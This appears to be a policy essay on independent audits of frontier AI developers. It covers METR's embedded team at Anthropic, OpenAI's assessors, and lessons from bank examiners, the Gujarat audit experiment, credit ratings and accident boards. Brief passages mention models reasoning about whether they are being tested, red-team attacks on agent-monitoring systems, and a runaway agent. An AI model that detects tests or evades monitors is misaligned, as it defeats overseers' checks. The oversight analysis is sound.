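To test a model, an auditor or examiner needs a version without the safeguards, as government testers do. She also needs its raw chain of thought, the unedited text the model generates while working through a problem, because it may include reasoning about whether the situation is a test. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies shared their most capable internal models and those models' raw chains of thought. METR planned to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting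 for releases, so the method can also cover models that a company never sells.

Training records show whether Corvane let the model practise on the auditor's questions. If it did, a good score means little. The auditor also needs to see how Corvane uses the model internally, including which systems it can reach and who would notice if it misbehaved. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported similar results at OpenAI, and nobody could have found the faults at either company by testing a model from outside.

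Finally, she has to see how the company makes decisions. If Corvane's safety team asked for two more weeks and a manager refused, no test of the model will reveal it, but meeting minutes and interviews might. METR used internal documents, written answers and staff interviews when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025.

Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should cover the whole company. They want auditors to look at misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They suggest that auditing organisations subcontract or form consortia, because few assessors are expert in all four areas.

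### Four levels of assurance

Two audits with the same conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much an auditor verified and how much she accepted from the company without checking.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mostly about particular systems | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
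| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements, with a wider view of company risks | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

AAL-4 is so demanding because the auditor has to show that something does not exist. She would need to show that the model she tested is the one running on Corvane's servers, and that Corvane is not training another one at a site she doesn't know about. Financial auditors handle a similar problem by asking a client's bank to confirm the balance directly. A cloud provider could confirm how much computing power Corvane rents, but nobody outside the company can do the same for data centres Corvane owns.

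Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If an auditor approved Corvane's model on the understanding that it had no internet access, her approval should end the day an engineer connects it.

Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to gain if demand for audits grows. The levels are still useful because an auditor who must declare AAL-1 cannot easily present a short review as a full investigation.

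### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators continuing access. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company had given six people equipment and workspace. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reported that they have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

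METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic gave up the right to veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

The first large result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models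 on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

Access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report let METR see how close the company's estimate of its AI-driven research speedup was to a factor of 2, which readers of the public version could not have known. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that the public report said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and wrote that the speedup might plausibly exceed that. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated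 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

They still cannot see most of the reasons. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it announced in October. METR began the work in August, which may explain the difference. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the aim was to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

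That is a legitimate reason, since publishing methods for faster AI research could speed up the race. But it applies to nearly all the evidence relevant to METR's question, because evidence of what speeds up Anthropic's research will usually interest its competitors too.

In late November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to give the committee the unredacted report but accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to boards and sometimes regulators, and a redacted one to the public. A second expert could then at least check whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence.

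### OpenAI's assessors, and the comparison with banks

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. It went further in mid-November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive their users, Transluce is known for tools that examine model behaviour, and Goodfire studies what happens inside a model. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

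Four assessors with different skills will probably notice more than one assessor would. But if each sees only its agreed part of the company, they may all miss a problem that falls between two parts. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, is an investor in Goodfire and so owns part of one of OpenAI's assessors. This isn't evidence of bias, but it shows how small the field is.

Anthropic compared its arrangement to the resident examiners that American regulators keep at the largest banks.

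| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors | Examiners at a US national bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's, but not unrestricted | Varies with each agreement | All the bank's affairs, with power to question staff under oath |
| Scope | Models, safety practices, incidents and risk management | Agreed with OpenAI for each assessor | Set by the regulator |
| Redaction | Narrow categories announced in October, any non-public information in the November assessment | Confidential information | The bank has no say, but the report stays secret |
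| Delay | METR published a week after its eleven weeks ended | OpenAI may request one | The regulator sets the timetable |
| Veto | None | Assessors publish independently | None |
| Payment | No money from Anthropic, but free use of its models | METR takes no company money, though the others may | Fees that the regulator sets and banks must pay |
| Termination | No law stops Anthropic from ending it | No law stops OpenAI from ending it | Only the government can withdraw the examiners |

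The AI assessors do better than bank examiners only on publication. An American bank's customers never see its examination report, and the bank is not allowed to disclose it. The examiners are far stronger on access and termination, because a bank that shuts them out is breaking the law.

Examiners with legal power can still miss what matters. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives run from London. The main bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation in 2013 found that the bank had left data on the portfolio out of its regular reports, and that the examiners had not followed up when traders repeatedly broke their risk limits. By comparison, METR has six people at Anthropic, which changes its products much faster than a bank does.

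In September, a month before Anthropic announced the team's arrival, Gyges (2026) answered the question in his title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, with a flat no. He objected that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that the two organisations are too close. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people she had lived with. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

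In May 2026, METR found that an Anthropic risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion (METR 2026), and it expected the company to revise the text. In November, it publicly disagreed with Anthropic again. These disagreements show that METR is not only trying to please Anthropic. But Gyges is right that Anthropic can end the arrangement, and so far METR has not told the company anything that would stop a product launch.

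Developers also have reason to worry, because every outsider with access gives thieves another way to steal from them. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. Attackers stole a key to public models in March, and in May they tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. Having the examiner work on the developer's premises and laptops, as Anthropic does, reduces this risk, but it also gives the company a record of what she looked at.

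### What developers have committed to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' published safety policies on 65 criteria. It found mechanisms for independent oversight "largely absent". Seven developers scored zero even for involving internal auditors, the employees who check a company's own managers and normally report to its board. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

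These scores measure a company's written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. SaferAI, the organisation behind the paper, also chose demanding criteria from aviation and nuclear power. A developer that adopted the best practices found across the twelve companies would still have scored only 54 per cent. Under the White House accord, six companies have since promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. Each company will choose and pay its own auditor.

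### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays the auditor comes from an experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

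The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant could not withhold it.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if the repeat measurements showed that theirs were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, where real measurements rarely cluster. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly where the plant did not choose it, so differences in honesty between auditors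 are unlikely to explain the improvement.

The plants' average emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary from plant to plant). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from honest reports to a regulator that could close them down. Gujarat later adopted random assignment as policy.

Part of this applies directly to AI, since an auditor who wants to keep a client has the same reason to be lenient whether she measures smoke or a model's cyberattack skills. Repeat checks may be easier for AI than for a chimney, whose emissions change from day to day, because a developer can store an exact copy of a model and a second team can run the same test on it months later. The law would only have to require the developer to keep the copy.

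Other parts of the Gujarat example apply less well to AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many firms that could take a standard measurement. There are about five large American AI developers and perhaps a dozen organisations that could examine one properly. If Corvane's auditor is drawn from four candidates, but one sells consulting to Corvane and another has a competitor as a shareholder, only two remain eligible. A lenient auditor is also harder to detect in AI, because there is no legal limit below which her readings might cluster, and much of her work is judgement about documents and interviews that a second team cannot repeat exactly.

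The experiment also changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat checks. The changes worked because the reports went to an authority with power over the plants. In most countries, an equally honest report on Corvane would go to no one who could act on it except Corvane itself.

### Credit ratings before 2008

The market for AI audits resembles the one for credit ratings, in which three agencies do most of the business and much of it comes from a few large customers. An agency rates how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors paid for ratings until about 1970, when the agencies began to charge borrowers instead. In the 2000s banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and needed top ratings to sell them. A bank that disliked one agency's preliminary opinion could take the deal to another.

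Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. The agencies eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities given the top rating that year. Pension funds that were allowed to hold only the safest investments had bought many of these securities.

Another cause was that the agencies' models assumed house prices would not fall across the whole country at once. Many investors with their own money at stake believed the same. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) isolates the effect of the fee. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did so in 1974. In between, Moody's tended to rate the same bond higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's also began charging borrowers, its ratings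 rose and the gap disappeared.

In 2010 the US Senate voted for a public board that would assign a rating agency to each new security of this kind, much as the researchers had assigned auditors in Gujarat. Critics argued that a rating agency with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well. The final law only ordered the SEC to study the idea. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never set up the board, so borrowers still choose their rating agencies.

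### Inspecting the auditors

Another remedy lets the company choose and pay its auditor but has a public body check the auditor's work. The United States adopted this approach in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit listed companies, selecting individual audits and reviewing the files. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

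These inspections seem to improve audits. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that let the board's inspectors in and others in countries that kept them out. Auditors whom the board could inspect warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The countries differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but the results are consistent with auditors working harder when someone may read their files.

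Inspections have to come as a surprise. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and between 2015 and 2017 its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and used them to revise the files beforehand. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. The AI field is small enough that inspectors and assessors would often be former colleagues, so the oversight body would have to guard its list of planned checks especially carefully.

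### Who should appoint and pay

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can quickly hire one whose skills suit its systems. This is the only arrangement that works without a new law, and a nervous developer may want a strict auditor. But evidence from Gujarat and the rating agencies suggests that the audits will be too favourable. A verifier licensed under the bills in Congress would also be tempted to favour a developer that chose it.

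METR has a different arrangement, in which the company chooses the assessor and donors pay. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, seven times CAISSI's annual budget. Donors have interests too. METR has received grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. METR also uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it assesses. Anthropic said in its announcement that an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally, and an assessor that needs the company's models for its research comes close to that kind of dependence.

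A pooled levy takes the fee out of the developer's hands. Six resident examiners at each of five developers, at the $1 million a year that Thomas gives as the pay of a good AI engineer, would cost

6 examiners × 5 developers × $1 million = $30 million a year

or $6 million for each developer. At Anthropic's February revenue that is about four hours' income. A levy does nothing about appointment, though. If Corvane still picks the examiner, she still has a reason to be agreeable, because she wants Corvane to pick her again.

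Public assignment removes that reason too. But it requires a public body to know which assessors are competent, and an assessor new to Corvane may need months to learn how its systems work. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, which is a form of public assignment in which the assessor is also a public employee.

With so few candidates, a lottery every year would waste much of what each assessor learns. A public body could instead draw the assessor from a short list of qualified organisations for a single term of perhaps three years, and pay her from the levy. Corvane could object to the choice by showing a specific conflict of interest, but could not otherwise refuse or dismiss her. Since she could not be reappointed, she would gain nothing by pleasing the company unless she hoped for a job there. Brundage and colleagues would require a waiting period for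 people moving between audit and industry in either direction.

### Signs of a compromised audit

Outsiders can see some warning signs, such as scores that repeatedly fall just short of a threshold. These deserve a second look, as the smoke readings in Gujarat did. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" was a mild example, and readers learned how narrow the margin was only because METR had seen the private version. A single result near a threshold proves nothing, since some honest results will fall there.

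A change of assessor soon after a critical report is a stronger sign, and so is a narrower scope the following year. A company can easily explain away either one alone, so it should have to publish its reason, and the departing assessor should be free to dispute it. Redactions are suspicious when they mainly remove unwelcome findings. Outsiders can't check this, so METR's right to comment on each redaction matters more than it may seem.

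The assessor's other business also matters. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators. The two companies had already announced a joint business group in December 2025, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture may do the job well, but it earns money when its clients adopt Claude, so a damaging finding could hurt its sales. Auditors should disclose such ties, along with their fees, on the first page of their reports.

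## Giving the public a part: disclosure, legislatures, citizens' panels and whistleblowers

Voters learn nothing from even the most candid audit of a developer if the regulator keeps it secret. People outside government and industry need ways to get the facts and to question the people in charge.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in early August 2026 but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked President Trump to publish it. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the coalition ranged from Public Citizen and Common Cause on the left to Americans for Prosperity,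 a conservative group founded by the Koch brothers.

The signatories wanted the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details disclosed. They argued that Congress needs to see the rules already in use before it writes a law on frontier AI, and that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview. A company that knows what the testers look for can prepare, which puts rivals without that knowledge at a disadvantage even if officials treat everyone fairly.

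There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Publishing the National Security Agency's classified tests could show foreign intelligence services which attacks the agency finds hard to carry out or to stop. Developers might also train their models on published questions, deliberately or by accident. The signatories accept that officials may have to withhold some portions. But the need to protect the tests doesn't justify keeping the public from knowing how long a review lasts, who decides or how a developer can object.

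### What to publish, and who decides

A disclosure law could treat a regulator's files like this:

| Material | What the public gets | What stays secret, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the review | Which models count, the timetable, who decides, how to appeal | Classified thresholds, with a fresh decision every year |
| Test results | The kind of danger, the score and the regulator's decision | Details of a software fault until the developer repairs it or 90 days pass, and weapons instructions permanently |
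| Test questions | Questions that testers no longer use | Current questions, until testers replace them |
| Incidents | The developer's name, the date and the harm | Victims' identities permanently, and open weaknesses until repair |
| Developers' methods | The subject and length of each removed passage | Training methods for two years, longer if the developer can show continuing harm |

The 90-day deadline comes from software security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, because companies without a deadline tend to put off repairs.

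Secrecy rules work badly when the person deciding what to withhold is the one publication would embarrass. California's SB 53 lets a developer remove passages from its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports held by the state are exempt from California's public records law, and the yearly summaries that start in 2027 will describe serious incidents in aggregate, without naming the companies involved.

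It would be better to let someone outside the dispute read the full text and rule on it. The US government already does something similar for classified documents. A panel of officials from several agencies hears appeals and has released at least some of the withheld text in most cases. Its members all work for the executive branch, though, so a judge would be a safer choice for AI.

### Whistleblowers

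A regulator cannot publish what a developer hides from it, and often only employees know that something is missing. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has barred frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The warning must concern a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each employee who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have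 dismissed her anyway.

These rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician at one of Corvane's data centres who noticed a secret training run would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

In May 2025, senators from both parties introduced a broader bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect all current and former employees and contractors, override their secrecy agreements once they make a protected report, and entitle anyone dismissed for reporting to reinstatement and double back pay. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A House draft, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section against retaliation.

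In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the Senate bill but find gaps in it. Outside evaluators often work as a developer's partners rather than its employees or contractors, so the bill would probably not protect them from retaliation by the developer. METR's six examiners at Anthropic seem to be in that position. The bill also protects a warning about a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it. Corvane could hold one meeting about a warning, do nothing more and argue in court that it had responded. The bill covers only violations of federal law, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 itself would get no federal protection.

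Neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill protects an employee who goes to a newspaper. Companies have reason to fear such disclosures, since the employee may be mistaken or may reveal methods that rivals want. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects public disclosure as a last resort, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. Gitau and colleagues propose a similar protection for the United States.

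### Hearings, subpoenas and audit offices

Legislators can question companies and officials in public, but Rep. Casar's exchange with Anthropic showed how little a letter from one member can achieve. Leicht complains that when companies do answer such letters, their own employees soon disavow the answers.

A congressional committee can go further and issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify. Lying to the committee is a crime. But if a company refuses to comply, a prosecution depends on the Justice Department, which answers to the president, and a civil suit may outlast the Congress that started it. The majority party also controls most subpoenas, so a committee may spare a company or agency that the majority wants to protect.

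Audit offices are slower and less partisan. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him, so the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* does not let the president dismiss him. The GAO can inspect most agencies' records, so it could check whether the White House had altered the findings of the Commerce Department's AI testers. It has little access to private companies unless they hold government contracts. Its recommendations are not binding, but by its own count, agencies in recent years have carried out at least 70 per cent of them within four years.

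Congress could also appoint a commission. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes one that would bring together committee leaders, former officials, independent experts, and public-interest and private-sector representatives, including AI developers. It would make its first report within six months and answer four questions:

1. What should the federal government do about AI, and which capabilities does it urgently need to build?
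2. What are developers and deployers responsible for, and how should the government enforce it?
3. How should developers, agencies and allied countries share information about risks?
4. Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

Baird, a former adviser to the Commerce secretary, points to the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001. She recalls that a private task force she helped convene published an intelligence-sharing plan within six months, and that the official commission took up its ideas. The precedent is encouraging, but that commission could issue subpoenas and did so to the Federal Aviation Administration and the Pentagon. Baird doesn't mention subpoenas. Without them, an AI commission would learn only what developers chose to tell it, and some of them would have seats on it. Legislators might also use the six months as an excuse to wait, although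 Baird wants them to require embedded reviewers and government safety reviews right away.

### Investigating accidents without punishing anyone

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable causes of transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent similar ones. It cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Congress moved it out of the Department of Transportation in 1975, partly because the board often had to criticise other parts of the department.

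After a crash, the board's investigators collect the evidence and enlist engineers from the manufacturer and the airline, but exclude the companies' lawyers and insurers. The board publishes its evidence, may hold a hearing, and votes on the cause in public. The Transportation secretary then has 90 days to answer each recommendation addressed to the department and must give reasons for rejecting any. Courts cannot admit the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, so engineers have less to fear from being frank.

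A board without enforcement powers, such as the NTSB, can get fast results when a minister agrees with it, but may wait years if legislators do not. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March, and the Transportation secretary acted on them immediately. The final report, about a year after the crash, contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations, the NTSB (2026) told Congress. But in February the NTSB (2026) complained that a House bill would omit many of the recommendations, including one to require a collision-warning system. In July the board's chair was still urging Congress to enact all 50, according to *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* (de Vries, 2026).

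The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016. The United States later set up a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. In 2024 the panel concluded that Microsoft's security failures had let Chinese hackers read senior officials' email. It had no subpoena power, but Microsoft cooperated. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the panel's members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American telephone companies.

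Leicht wants the government to send outside evaluators such as METR into a developer after an incident. He notes that after one recent incident, the evaluators got six days to investigate and then had to explain publicly everything they had not been allowed to do. Because he doubts that Congress will act in time, he suggests that the White House call the developer and ask it to let the evaluators in. He calls this arrangement objectionable but thinks it is the only one available.

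It would probably work on companies that want to stay on good terms with the president. But the White House could choose not to call when an incident embarrasses an ally or one of its own agencies, whereas the NTSB investigates without being asked. An AI board would also need rules on evidence, because logs are easier to destroy than wreckage. Corvane could delete a runaway agent's logs in seconds, so the law would have to make developers preserve the logs and an exact copy of the model.

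### Whom people trust

Surveys give a rough idea of who people want to do this work. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 Gallup survey on who should test AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover regulation and disputes over safety. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a survey of French-speaking Switzerland.

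| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Who should test and evaluate AI systems' safety before release? | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | Who should generally have the final say when government and AI companies disagree over safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
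| Navigator Research | Americans, October 2026 | Which three do you most trust to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organisation 21%, none of those listed 17% |
| EPFL AI Center | 734 Swiss residents, 2025 | Who should bear the primary responsibility for governing AI? | Swiss government 31%, don't know 27%, independent bodies 17%, technology companies 6% |

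People prefer independent experts for testing AI, but support for governments is higher when the question is who should have the last word. British answers are similar. Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* describes a survey of more than 3,500 people in which nearly nine in ten thought it important that the government or regulators could halt risky AI products. These results fit an arrangement where outside experts test a model and a public authority decides what to do about it.

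The polls don't show that voters have thought the arrangement through. Review by "independent experts" is easy to support when nobody has to say who appoints or pays them. In the Verasight survey, 89 per cent supported independent review before deployment. But when asked whether the government or Anthropic was the better judge of a model's safety, 56 per cent said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Some support does remain when the question mentions a drawback. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent of Americans would require developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

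Trust in government also seems to shift with elections. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that by February 2026, with a Republican in the White House, Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. A regulator that voters see as the president's may lose the confidence of half the country whenever the presidency changes parties.

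### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel gives a small group of people time to learn about a subject before they give their opinions. The EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva held one in November 2025. They wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses, and 734 people completed a survey. Of these, 177 were willing and available to spend four days on the panel. The organisers drew 40 of them at random, weighting the draw so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.

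The weighting corrected some of the bias that comes from relying on volunteers. Graduates made up 44 per cent of the survey's respondents and 49 per cent of the volunteers, but about 38 per cent of the final group. The weighting could not correct for the absence of the nine in ten people who had not answered the letter.

Members heard from experts and politicians and chose issues on the first weekend, then drafted proposals on the second. They agreed on 20, including a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit compliance with ethical standards. They also wanted citizens to help assess how well politicians carry out AI policy.

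The organiser had an interest in one of the panel's recommendations. A professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the main introduction to AI, and the panel later recommended long-term funding for AI research, naming EPFL as an example. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so few felt pushed, but a panel on AI would be more convincing if the host did not work in the field. The organisers published the proposals in February 2026 and promised to publicise them, but no authority had to reply.

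Ireland has gone a little further. A patients' organisation there convened 24 people from September to December 2024 to consider AI in healthcare. They made 25 recommendations and called for strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). A parliamentary committee later recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI and had to repeat the request in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

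Ireland's citizens' assemblies have influenced policy when parliament had agreed in advance to consider their conclusions. The assembly that recommended liberalising abortion law in 2017 reported to parliament, which put the question to a referendum the following year. An AI law could oblige the regulator to answer a panel in public within, say, three months. A panel's 40 members are as well placed as anyone to say how much delay they would accept for a given reduction in risk, though they can't judge whether a model resisted jailbreaking for long enough.

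### Meta's Oversight Board and a layered scheme

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, has a longer record than any comparable body. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and reports that Meta has implemented, is implementing or says it already does 74 per cent of them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* puts the figure at 80 per cent of 326, but includes recommendations that Meta is only exploring for feasibility.

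Neither figure measures how often the Board changed what Meta did. A more detailed list from Meta for the second half of 2025 covers 89 recommendations. Meta had completed 21 of them, or about a quarter, while 49 were in progress, 17 were long-term and two would get no further updates. The list omits most older recommendations, so it doesn't give the Board's overall success rate, but it does show how much counting recommendations "in progress" can raise a headline figure.

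Some of the changes are useful. After the Board's advice, Meta began telling nearly all affected users when it had restricted their posts because a government reported them as illegal, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The Board has had less influence over Meta's largest decisions. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hate speech. Three months later, the Board criticised the company for acting hastily.

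The Board's main tool would also work less well for AI, because a developer can't recall a downloadable model the way Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post. The Just Security essay acknowledges that reacting to individual cases is too slow for AI and calls for an oversight body that can issue guidance before harm spreads. It proposes that civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and "user councils" work alongside that body, and that an industry-wide fund pay for the work so that no single company could cut off funding. It also recommends that the Board present its annual report to Meta's directors and make it available to shareholders.

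Spreading the work this way makes it harder for one company or government to silence everyone. But a user council has no more right to enter Corvane's offices than any member of the public. Unless the law gives at least one of these bodies access, they will all comment on the same published documents.

### The UN scientific panel

The United Nations has created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which no single company or government controls. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch. They serve in a personal capacity until February 2029 and must report every year. They published a preliminary report in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first full report in 2027.

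The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", according to its *Preliminary Report* (2026). It can tell every government what the evidence shows, which is most valuable to countries without their own testing laboratory. But it has no right to inspect models and cannot recommend that a particular one stay off the market.

The General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, as Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported. American opposition can't remove the members, but it makes the US government less likely to press American developers to share unpublished information with the panel.

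## Judging whether an arrangement works: measures and a real incident

A government can set up an AI regulator, and a developer can let in an auditor, without changing when or how any model is released. Rosenbacke and colleagues explain this with institutional theory. Organisations often adopt structures that make them look legitimate and then carry on as before. A committee may have no influence, or staff may routinely bypass a policy that is binding on paper, so outsiders have to look for the effects of oversight to tell whether it works.

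### An answer that someone can check

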